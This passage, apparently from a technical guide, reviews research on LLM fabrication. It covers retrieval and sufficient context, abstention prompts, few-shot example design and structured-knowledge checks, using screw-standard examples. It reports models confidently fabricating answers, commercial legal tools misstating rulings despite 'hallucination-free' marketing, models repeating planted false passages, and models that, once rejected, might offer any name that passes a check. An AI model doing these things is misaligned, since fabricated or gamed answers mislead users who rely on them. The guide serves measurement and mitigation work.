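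An oracle test can be too easy if it also removes the unhelpful passages that a real search returns. Setiawan filled all five places in the context with correct passages, repeating them where a question had only one or two. When two of the five places went to highly ranked passages without the answer, exact-match accuracy on the questions the models answered fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%, but the study used three small models and short contexts. It is closer to real use to keep the search results and replace the lowest-ranked passage with the correct one, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did in *GRACE* to build training data.

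### The Sufficient Context study

The oracle method assumes that someone knows which passages contain enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question Q and a context C as having sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ to Q is plausible given the information in C.

The definition does not require the tester to know the right answer, so a live system can apply it. It also allows A′ to be false. An old catalogue that lists DIN 912 as the current standard is sufficient context for the screw question, even though that listing is wrong. A model may combine facts from several passages but may not assume links that the text does not state. If the context supports several answers, it is sufficient only if it also shows which one applies.

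The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label examples in bulk and checked its labels against human labels on 115 difficult question-context pairs. It was 93% accurate with one worked example in its prompt and 87% accurate without one. Checking whether the known answer appeared in the text was 81% accurate. Gemini made about eight errors with the one-example prompt, and with so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 87% and 96%. Three of the four datasets used for this check were not used in the main analysis.

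That analysis covered 1,452 questions from FreshQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two often require a model to combine several facts. The rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions, even though every question in that dataset comes with 20 supporting snippets and is classed as answerable. A benchmark's "correct" passage may therefore not be a true oracle passage.

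The study tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024 and now several generations old. With sufficient context, the three larger models usually answered correctly, but when they failed, they tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With insufficient context, wrong answers were much more common. Like AA-Omniscience, the study counts every wrong answer as a hallucination.

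Its best-known finding is that adding context made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without retrieval to 52% with it, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that the presence of any related text makes a model more confident. Part of the fall is desirable, since the models also gave more correct answers. Gemini's 100% is hard to interpret, because a model that declines every question is probably reacting to the prompt rather than to gaps in its knowledge.

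The larger models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the answer came from training, sometimes it was a guess between two options, and sometimes the context supplied one missing step in a longer chain of reasoning. A system that abstains whenever the context is insufficient would lose these answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the rater's label and the language model's stated confidence, and made the system abstain when the predicted risk of error was high. This increased the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

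### What later work changes

*Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) also reports that models fabricate answers when the context is insufficient, but it tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it does not show whether newer models do the same. More recent experiments suggest that this behaviour depends heavily on instructions.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions on topics such as immigration and university admissions, with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. When the prompt only presented the material, Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. A stricter judge model found somewhat more unsupported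 claims, but the rates still fell from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

The study is a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person. It also counts unsupported claims even when they are true, so the rates before the instruction overstate fabrication. Still, the effect is far too large to be explained by the scoring. The instruction had a modest drawback for Llama, which withheld 7% of the answers that the material contained. Most of the remaining errors were exaggerations of the source. If the material said that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, a model might reply that the required score is 6.5.

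Setiawan's results are consistent with this. Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B received five passages that looked relevant but lacked the answer. When explicitly told to abstain if information was missing, they answered no more than about 1% of the questions. Without that instruction, Llama and Qwen still answered fewer than 4%, but the reply format required them to choose between "answer" and "abstain", which may have encouraged caution. When every passage was correct, the instruction reduced the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been right.

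Retrieval can make a model abstain more. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI agent system for research groups, tested three models with the top five search results placed in the context, and all three scored worse than they did without retrieval. Qwen3.8's abstention rate rose from 4% without documents to 50% with them, and Qwen3.6's from 23% to 75%. When the search missed the relevant document, the models treated the abstracts they had as authoritative and concluded that the information was unavailable. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

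Context therefore does not always lower abstention. Documents can encourage a model to guess or discourage it from using what it knows, depending on the model, the instructions and the quality of the search. In a comparison, the arm without retrieval needs an equally clear instruction about abstaining. Otherwise, a difference between the arms may come from the wording instead of the documents.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. GRACE does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Its training data pairs questions with search results that either include the supporting passages or have had them removed. GRACE rewards the model for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is, the model gets a further reward for quoting the right passage and answering correctly. If it isn't, the model may still answer from its own knowledge, but only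 with a warning.

The results differ sharply between the two models. The figures are the percentages of replies that a judge model accepted. For unanswerable questions, the judge accepted only replies that indicated the evidence was insufficient.

| Model and test set | Answerable, before → after | Unanswerable, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 79 → 74 | 42 → 75 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 90 → 92 | 61 → 66 |
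| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 71 → 70 | 31 → 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27 → 89 | 89 → 45 |

On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, training made both models much better at recognising missing evidence, with little loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, Llama's score on unanswerable questions was much lower after training. Its high score beforehand probably reflected a general reluctance to answer, since it had given acceptable replies to only 27% of answerable questions. Training removed that reluctance, along with some useful caution. Each result comes from a single training run, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

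If the reward does not account for missing evidence, training a model to use documents can teach it to answer even when they do not contain the answer. The researchers also tested ARENA, an earlier training method with this kind of reward. An 8-billion-parameter ARENA model recognised only 0.4% of the unanswerable QASPER questions.

### When the documents are wrong

Telling a model to rely on the retrieved documents reduces fabrication, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat the documents' errors. Repeating an error is not fabrication, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

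Setiawan tested this by changing the answer in one passage, such as replacing the singer Tami Lynn's name with "Anne Archer", and adding four passages that did not contain the answer. Models that had almost always abstained when evidence was missing answered 41.6% of the questions, despite the explicit instruction to abstain. Of those responses, 63% repeated the planted answer. The altered passage still meets the definition of sufficient context because it contains a plausible answer, so checking only for sufficiency would not lead a model to abstain.

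Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, ran a similar test on 15 systems, including recent commercial models. They asked each model the questions without documents and kept those it answered correctly. They then supplied a passage edited to support a particular wrong answer and measured how often the model switched to that answer. They used a strict prompt, with instructions to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and a soft prompt, which allowed the model to overrule them.

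In the main results, the strict prompt produced more switching than the soft one in every comparison, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points depending on the dataset. When the false answer was near the beginning of the passage, GPT-5.6 switched on 20.4% of the trivia questions under the strict prompt and 7.9% under the soft one. Averaged across all systems, switching was most common when the false answer was near the end of the passage and least common when it was in the middle, though not every model followed this order.

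The strict prompt did not make up for this with better accuracy on unedited documents, where the two prompts performed almost equally on the trivia questions. In a separate check of two 8-billion-parameter models, Zhou and colleagues found no clear evidence that the strict prompt helped the models correct answers they had originally got wrong.

The two studies don't conflict, because Zhou and colleagues did not test missing evidence and Mohammadi did not test false evidence. Mohammadi's instruction was also milder, as it did not tell the models to believe documents that seemed wrong. Neither study identifies one best prompt. A collection of current, verified standards justifies a stricter instruction than a folder of old catalogues does. The test collection should contain errors if the real one does.

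### Retrieval in commercial legal tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three finished retrieval products on 202 legal queries, which they wrote or collected and registered in advance. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May 2024. People with legal training scored the responses, counting one as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

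Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of queries, and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. Their makers had promoted retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations, and LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. That claim could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of queries, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only about 20%, because most of its responses were incomplete. Among responses that were either accurate or hallucinated, the hallucination rates were roughly 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each answer had more chances to contain an error.

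Many of the errors were misreadings, not fabrications. In several of the published examples, Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the court had decided in a real case. In another example, it did fabricate, quoting a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Better search would not necessarily fix a misreading, because the right case may already have been in the context.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. The products probably differed from GPT-4 in their models, prompts and filters, and the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The figures are also more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests. The figures are good evidence that adding retrieval did not eliminate hallucination in 2024, but they do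 not give the error rates of current legal tools.

### Retrieval and rare names

An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged, isolates the effect of retrieval much better. *Aria* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports an ablation of a system that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The task is a good test for invented names because a translation has to use the exact names in Lean's library, Mathlib, and Lean's compiler rejects a name that does not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, interpreted one conjecture correctly but used "IsNil", which is not in Mathlib.

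Aria breaks a statement into concepts and searches Mathlib for each one. If a concept is missing, Aria defines it. In an ablation, the researchers turned off the search and had the language model recall the concepts' names from memory. On 14 conjectures in algebra, the number of successes fell from six (42.9%) to zero.

The effect was much smaller on FATE-X, a set of difficult algebra problems from doctoral exams and research papers. The share of translations that compiled fell from 69% to 61%. Final accuracy, which also requires the translation to have the right meaning, fell only from 44% to 43% in the paper's results table, although the paper's discussion describes the larger drop as the one in final accuracy.

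The researchers attribute the contrast to what happens after a wrong guess. When the compiler reports an unknown name, Aria can try again up to 16 times, which on FATE-X was often enough for the model to find the right name by trial and error. On the conjectures, the model invented library definitions and treated them as real, so Aria did not write the definitions it needed.

This suggests that retrieval helps most with names that a model has rarely seen. With more common names, the model may recall the right one or correct a near miss after a program rejects its first answer. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure how common the names were, and the conjectures were also harder and required more new definitions. Removing the compiler's feedback instead of the search also reduced success on the conjectures to 0%, so retrieval was necessary there but not sufficient.

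A tester can check whether retrieval helps more with rare identifiers by grouping the test items by how often each identifier appears in public text and reporting the effect of retrieval separately for common and rare ones. If the test consists mostly of common parts, the model will answer many questions correctly without retrieval, and the overall result will understate how much retrieval helps with rare parts.

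## Setting up the few-shot arm: what examples can and cannot teach

Few-shot examples don't normally contain the fact the model lacks, so they can reduce fabrication mainly by teaching the model when to abstain. Badly chosen examples can increase fabrication.

### What the examples convey

Suppose the manufacturer keeps a register of its parts and their standards, and takes its examples from there. The model sees the examples but not the register. In this prompt, every example has an answer:

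> Part: plain washer, large series, product grade C. Standard: ISO 7093-2.
>
> Part: hexagon socket button head screw. Standard: ISO 7380-1.
>
> Part: locking clamp for a sensor cable. Standard:

This version includes a part with no entry:

> Part: plain washer, large series, product grade C. Standard: ISO 7093-2.
>
> Part: support bracket for a cable tray. Standard: not in the register.
>
> Part: locking clamp for a sensor cable. Standard:

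Both prompts show the output format (a bare designation), the range of possible answers (ISO standards, not brand names) and the level of detail (no edition year). Only the version with the bracket shows that the model may reply without a number.

Models pick up such patterns readily. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, used questions with several correct answers each. When they listed the example answers alphabetically, the order of Llama 2's answers was about 94% alphabetical, compared with 51% to 59% when the example answers were in random order. Alphabetical examples also led to 1.5 more answers on average, and each extra answer could be fabricated.

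A pattern in the examples can also mislead the model. Both designations in the first prompt end in a suffix, "-2" or "-1". If the next part were a hexagon socket head cap screw, the model might follow the pattern and write "ISO 4762-1", which does not exist. Adding an example whose designation has no suffix would reduce this risk.

Neither prompt contains the clamp's standard, so a model that doesn't already know it can only abstain or guess. Identifiers that follow a rule are an exception. If a company labels an M8 screw 30 mm long "CS-08-30", a few such examples may be enough for the model to work out the code for another screw.

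A model cannot check a register it has not seen, so the instructions should define "not in the register" as the reply to give when the model cannot identify the standard. Examples of abstention may also teach the wrong cue. If the only such example is a bracket made to a customer's drawing, the model may abstain on custom parts and keep guessing about unfamiliar standard ones. These examples should therefore closely resemble the answered ones.

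### Early findings on labels and order

Two studies from the GPT-3 era still influence advice on choosing examples. In one, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the answers in the examples have to be right. They gave six language models, each used in two ways, 16 examples of classification or multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing them with random English words, which hid the range of possible answers, lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models generated the labels directly, one of the two ways tested. Using more than eight examples barely improved performance.

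Wrong answers in the examples could still do harm in a test of standards. The models in that study chose from a few options, so the examples mainly had to show what the task was. A question about a standard's number offers no options, and the model may repeat a wrong number from an example.

Later work found that the effect of wrong labels depends on the model and the task:

- *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a test with reversed labels, such as "negative" for positive reviews. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but large ones followed it, and their accuracy fell well below 50%. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) describes the same pattern, including in chat models.
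- *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) notes that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, weakened their ability to follow reversed labels.
- In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Llama 2 70B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of reviews held steady until more than half of the labels were random, although its predictions became less certain.
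- In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), models inferred a rule from labelled examples and then applied it. On four datasets, reversing the labels barely changed their predictions.

A mistake in an example could therefore harm one model in a comparison more than another, so testers should check every example.

The order of the examples also matters. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Changing only the order of the examples could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model tended to predict labels that were common in the examples or appeared near the end.

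Newer models are still sensitive to the order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters as well as GPT-5. Reordering the examples changed performance about as much as replacing them with different ones. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) kept the same five examples in the same order but moved the whole block. In question-answering tasks, putting the block after the question instead of before it changed more than 30% of the answers without making them more accurate. Larger models were generally more stable.

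### Choosing the examples

**Number and selection.** A single set of examples can give a misleading result. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) reports a test in which models extracted fields and their values from forms, scored from 0 to 1 on how closely the extracted values matched the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.552 without examples. With five different sets of three examples, all from forms of medium complexity, it scored between 0.537 and 0.618, so testing only one set could have suggested that examples help this model or that they harm it. LLaMA 3 8B improved with every set, from 0.359 to at least 0.553. Adding more examples did not steadily improve either model.

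The score does not measure fabrication because it ignores invented fields, but the procedure is worth copying. The researchers used a program to draw 20 sets of examples from the training forms and finalized the sets before running the test. They also logged prompt lengths and found that one set was so long that part of every form Qwen had to read was cut off, so they excluded that result.

A tester can run the examples in several random orders and report the average, or choose one order using separate development questions. Li and colleagues found that the second method worked nearly as well as choosing an order using the test answers. A tester who chooses an order should try the same number of orders for each model, because a model tuned over 50 orders has an advantage over one tuned over five.

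A model may answer too readily if most of the examples contain an answer, and abstain too often if most of them abstain. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, compared a prompt with ordinary examples to one that included examples of refusals, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of questions. The share of correct answers was lower with the refusal examples in all eight comparisons, by 7 to 19 percentage points.

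The quality of the abstentions varied widely. An and Xu counted an abstention as justified if the model had answered the same question wrongly when given ordinary examples. Their score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the model's abstentions that were justified with the share of those wrongly answered questions on which it abstained. Llama scored 33 on one set of questions and 68 on another, and Qwen ranged from 15 to 69. Part of this variation probably comes from the questions, since a high score is easier to get when more abstentions would be justified. Still, a balance that works for one model and task may not suit another, so a tester should try at least two balances.

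The examples in a few-shot arm can be fixed or retrieved. Fixed examples are the same for every question, which makes the arm easy to describe and repeat. Retrieved examples are solved cases chosen because they resemble the question. Lee and colleagues note that similar examples tend to improve performance, but they also make it easier for the model to copy an answer that almost fits. For a socket head cap screw, the search might return a button head screw, and the model might repeat its standard, ISO 7380-1. If the pool includes the tested part itself, the example supplies the answer and the arm becomes a retrieval arm, so the tester should remove all test items from the pool.

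### How examples cause fabrication

Few-shot examples can introduce errors when the model copies details from them. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 four examples of simple factual questions, such as where a person was born. On new questions, it repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat would have been correct for only 24.7% of the questions. At least a quarter of all its answers were therefore wrong copies. Copying a standard's number usually gives a wrong answer that still refers to a real standard, but copying a date, a quantity or a person's name may produce a claim that nothing supports.

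Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, found an extreme case of a model copying from its examples. They asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model to replace personal details in documents with realistic fake ones. The model was supposed to invent details, so its output was not fabrication, but the task made copying easy to see. When every prompt used the same three examples, the model replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with "Alice Johnson", and a Chinese address with one in Boston. It had copied both the name and the Boston address directly from the examples.

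Sadani and Kumar largely fixed this by matching the examples to the language or date format of each input and rotating them. The model then replaced Chinese names with other Chinese names, though it still copied from the small pool of matching examples. They report that all 482 calls succeeded with the new prompts, but they checked only for replies that were empty, consisted of punctuation or repeated the input, so that figure does not measure copying from the examples. A better check is to search every reply for names, dates and numbers that appear in the examples.

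Examples can also teach a model that every question has an answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens when the model could not have answered the example questions itself. Such examples show plausible answers with no visible source, and the model may imitate them. To test this, they sorted examples by whether the model could already answer them. On three sets of questions with several answers each, neither the examples it could answer nor those it could not were consistently better. Examples it could partly answer did best in most comparisons, but by less than a point.

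They measured accuracy, so the link to fabrication remains a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, it complicates comparisons between models, because an example familiar to one model may be unfamiliar to another. The tester can ask each model the example questions beforehand and report how many it answers correctly.

### Examples that affect unrelated answers

Examples can influence a model's replies even when their content is unrelated to the question. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Each prompt began with five examples of a request to think of a number, each followed by an answer. The versions differed in the kind of number given as the answer, such as arbitrary numbers, lucky numbers, emergency numbers or extremist codes. Abram ran each version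 100 times.

Without examples, the models mainly chose scientists, artists, activists and similar figures as guests. With number examples of any kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more villains, criminals and authoritarian leaders. After the extremist codes, a few of its lists contained only Nazi leaders. The shift in Claude Opus 4.6 was a quarter to half as large as in Sonnet, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no shift.

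Abram suggests that Haiku lacks the cultural associations needed to connect the numbers with people, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The experiment covered only one task and one company's models, and it did not measure fabrication, because a guest list makes no factual claims. It does show that a stronger model is not necessarily better at ignoring irrelevant examples.

When another version used nonsense words such as "blarn" as the answers, Sonnet produced more nonsense instead of a guest list in about 40% of its replies. Such copying could ruin a few-shot arm if the examples look very different from the test questions.

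### Worked reasoning and reasoning models

Examples can include the reasoning that leads to each answer. This once helped models that would otherwise answer without reasoning, but many newer models write out their reasoning anyway. Two studies found that examples with reasoning made such models less accurate on reasoning problems, but neither study measured fabrication.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested three Qwen3 models and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The test problems came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each one, they retrieved similar problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved and used its reasoning as examples. All five models did worse with examples than without. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points on AIME and 1 to 5 on GPQA. Three examples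 lowered it by up to 35 points on AIME and 4 to 8 on GPQA.

Wang and colleagues give two explanations for why examples lowered accuracy. Sometimes the model mistook the new problem for a similar-looking example and copied the example's steps. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied a method that ignored the new problem's condition. In other cases, the model failed to apply a useful strategy from the example. Removing the examples before the model wrote its final answer recovered some of the lost accuracy, which supports the copying explanation.

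*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, with two general models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. The middle column gives the best result with worked examples from the dataset.

| Model | Problem only | Worked examples | "Let's think step by step" |
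|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 74.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 87.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 80.3 | 81.4 |

Examples hurt Mathstral and helped Llama. Qwen lost only one point, although the paper's text gives its best score with examples as 83.4%, which would make the loss about five points. Pushkin and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show a model how to reason, but they also require it to imitate an unfamiliar style and format. A model that already reasons well gains little from the guidance and is still distracted. Examples written by the models themselves did much less harm to Mathstral and slightly helped Qwen, which fits this explanation.

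The study also shows how scoring can make examples look more helpful than they are. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for answers in the dataset's format, but 86.9% when the researchers instead asked the model to extract the final number from the same solutions. With 16 examples, the two methods gave 81.1% and 84.5%. The extra examples had mostly taught Qwen the format, though the program's scores alone would suggest that they had greatly improved its reasoning. A fabrication test can go wrong in the same way, so every arm needs the same format instructions.

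### The instruction-only arm

Llama's results in the table show why a few-shot arm needs a control. Worked examples raised its accuracy by 13 points, but the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised it by 14 with no examples. Without that comparison, the examples would have seemed necessary for the gain.

The same problem arises with abstention. An example with the answer "not in the register" shows a case where the model should abstain, but it also indicates that abstaining is allowed, which an instruction alone could do. An and Xu's comparison cannot separate the two effects because they changed the instruction and the examples together.

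Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, show how much an instruction can do without worked examples. They gave seven models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions that lacked necessary information or contained contradictions. The basic prompt asked for a solution. A milder cue added that the model could say the problem was unsolvable, stronger cues said it very likely was, and the strongest also described the possible reasons.

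All seven models abstained more often on unsolvable problems as the cues grew stronger, and they rarely abstained on solvable ones. Simple classifiers trained to read the models' internal activity showed that, in most models, the mild cue more often changed the signal for what the model would say about solvability than the signal for whether the problem was solvable. This suggests the models often had the relevant information but did not act on it without a cue.

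Only the mild wording suits an instruction-only arm. About 78% of the problems were unsolvable, so "very likely unsolvable" was an accurate hint about the test, which real users usually can't provide. The strongest prompt was also used only on unsolvable problems, so its effect on solvable ones is unknown. Detecting a flaw in a problem is different from recognising that one does not know a fact, so the size of the effect may not carry over to standards or citations.

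For factual questions, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) provides a useful pair of prompts. One asks for a short answer, and the other also tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain. A tester can build on this with four arms:

1. The question alone.
2. The question with an instruction to abstain when unsure.
3. The same instruction with examples that all contain answers.
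4. The same instruction with a mix of answered and abstained examples.

Comparing arms 1 and 2 shows the effect of the instruction. Comparing arms 2 and 4 shows what the mixed examples add, and comparing arms 3 and 4 shows the effect of including abstentions. Arms 3 and 4 should have the same number of examples.

The instruction alone may sometimes leave few unsupported claims for examples to prevent. In Mohammadi's study, a single sentence of instruction nearly eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's unsupported claims. Examples might still have affected how many answerable questions the model refused.

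A prompt that seems to contain only instructions can still include examples. The "I don't know" prompt illustrates its answer format with "I don't know", "3 times" and "New York". These are sample answers without questions, and a model could copy them. Placeholders such as "[answer]" avoid this. The same format line should appear in all four arms.

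## Setting up the structured-knowledge arm: from facts in the prompt to enforced limits

A structured-knowledge arm can range from a few extra lines in the prompt to software that rejects every value that did not come from a database. The tester has to decide how strictly the knowledge limits the model's output. The table lists the methods from least to most strict.

| Method | What it makes impossible | What it leaves possible |
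|---|---|---|
| Ontology text in the prompt | Nothing | Ignoring or misreading the text, inventing a value |
| Facts fetched from a knowledge graph | Nothing | The same errors, plus fetching the wrong facts |
| Choice from a verified candidate list | Invented entries among the candidates | Naming something off the list, choosing the wrong candidate |
| Checking after generation | Releasing an answer that fails the check | A wrong answer that passes, or no answer at all |
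| Constrained decoding | Writing anything off the list | A wrong entry from the list |
| Typed results from tools | Recording a value that no tool returned | A tool's answer to the wrong question, an error in the tool |

Even the strictest methods guarantee only that an answer is valid, meaning it is one of the permitted values. A valid answer can still be incorrect. For example, ISO 7380-1 could be a permitted value, but it is the wrong standard for a hexagon socket head cap screw.

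### Knowledge in the prompt

The simplest method is to paste an ontology into the prompt. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues did this with the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes and 800 axioms (formal statements, for instance that no meat topping is also a cheese topping). They asked six models 51 questions and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how close its meaning was to a reference answer. The table shows four of the models. Its last three columns use the same ontology in different notations.

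| Model | Question only | RDF/XML | Manchester | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.7 | 34.7 | 12.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.5 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.4 | 55.2 | 48.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 50.4 |

The ontology hurt the smallest model in every notation. For Llama 3.3 70B, it helped by nine points in one notation and hurt by seven in another, with nothing else changed. A tester who tries only one notation could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the knowledge itself, so it makes sense to compare a few on separate development questions.

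The paper concludes that ontologies reduce hallucinations, but its similarity scores do not measure hallucination. An answer can score low because it is wordy, and an invented topping can score high because it resembles the right one. The researchers themselves distrusted similarity scores when they compared their two human annotators' answers. The annotators agreed on 48% of the questions by similarity score and on 76% according to a judge model.

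A large ontology will not fit in a prompt, so many systems fetch only the relevant facts from a knowledge graph. *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference* (Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch, 2025) reviews nine such methods. In most of them, a language model first picks out the entities in the question. A program then finds each entity in the graph, follows its links and writes the results as text. For the screw, it might follow one link from "hexagon socket head cap screw" to "ISO 4762" and another from there to the withdrawn "DIN 912".

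Like keyword search, this fails if the user writes "Allen bolt" and the graph contains only the official name. Most of the nine methods do not address this problem, but three handle it by searching for names with similar meanings.

Eight of the methods put the facts in the prompt, where the model can misread or ignore them, as it can any retrieved passage. The remaining method returns the entity it finds in the graph directly as the answer. The model cannot alter that answer, but it can still misidentify the part or the link the user asked about. This method also handles only questions that a single link can answer.

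### Choosing from a verified list

A program can also do the searching and filtering itself and leave the model to present the results. *TRACE* (Hasan, Cure and Sarkar, 2026) does this for a directory of about 800 food pantries in Kansas. It splits each request into conditions on structured fields, such as the county, and conditions on free text, such as whether visitors need identification. The program applies the structured conditions exactly, checks the text of the remaining pantries, and gives the matches to the model. If none match, it fetches the next batch.

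The researchers tested 16 models on 1,000 synthetic requests with four versions of the directory. One was a plain text index, and the other three added a graph that linked pantries to their locations, their opening hours, or both. The table shows averages across the models. "Conditions met" is the share of requests for which the recommendations satisfied every stated condition, and "outside the directory" is the share for which the model recommended at least one pantry that the directory does not list. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for the program's top three candidates, before any model has written a reply.

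| Version | Conditions met | Outside the directory | Candidate quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text index only | 64.15% | 10.54% | 0.39 |
| Location graph | 82.37% | 3.50% | 0.71 |
| Hours graph | 85.50% | 2.59% | 0.64 |
| Location and hours graph | 88.48% | 2.12% | 0.86 |

Every model did much better with any of the graphs than with the text index. Even with the fullest graph, however, GPT-5.5 recommended pantries outside the directory on 0.61% of requests and Qwen2.5 0.5B on 5.39%. Such a recommendation is not always a fabrication, because the pantry may exist but be missing from the directory. It does show that putting a verified list in the prompt does not force the model to stay within it. A program that compared every recommended name with the directory could catch these remaining cases.

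The experiment does not show that a graph is necessary. The graphs allowed an exact filter for "Sedgwick County", whereas the text index had to search for it, but an ordinary table with a county column would allow the same filter. The reference answers also came from strictly filtering the structured fields, much as the graph versions do, which favours the graphs on candidate quality. This matters less for recommendations outside the directory, because anyone can check those against the list.

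Hasan and colleagues attribute the gains to better retrieval, but their figures only partly fit that explanation. The hours graph produced worse candidates than the location graph but better final answers, even though half of the requests asked only about location. Eight of the 16 models also met slightly more conditions with one of the simpler graphs than with the combined one, but these differences were all below 1.5 percentage points and may be due to chance.

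### Checking the finished answer

A program can enforce a list of valid identifiers by checking the model's reply after generation, whereas including the list in the prompt only guides the model. The program compares each identifier in the reply with a registry and rejects the reply if any are not registered. With an ontology, it can also check whether terms are combined correctly. For example, if the ontology's rules state that only threaded parts have a pitch, the program can reject a database query for the pitch of a washer, even though both terms exist. Babaei Giglou and colleagues describe earlier systems that test generated queries in this way and repair those that break a rule.

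Free text needs more steps. One method in the review by Wagner and colleagues lets the model answer freely, then splits the answer into single facts and turns them into smaller questions. It then searches the graph for a path that supports each fact, and keeps or corrects the answer accordingly.

The tester has to decide how many times the model may retry and what happens when the retries run out. After repeated rejections, a model may give any name that passes. If it first writes "ISO 4762-3" and is told only that the number is not on the list, it may try ISO 7380-1 next. The program should therefore let the model abstain at every attempt and return an abstention if the last attempt fails.

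Logging the first attempts also shows how often the model would have fabricated without the check, which is what most readers want to know. Constrained decoding hides this rate because the software blocks invented identifiers before the model can write them.

### Constrained decoding step by step

Suppose a company's approved list contains three codes: ISO 4014 for hexagon head bolts, ISO 7380-1 for button head screws and ISO 7093-2 for large washers. The software also permits the reply "none of these". A user asks about a hexagon socket head cap screw, but its standard, ISO 4762, is missing from the list.

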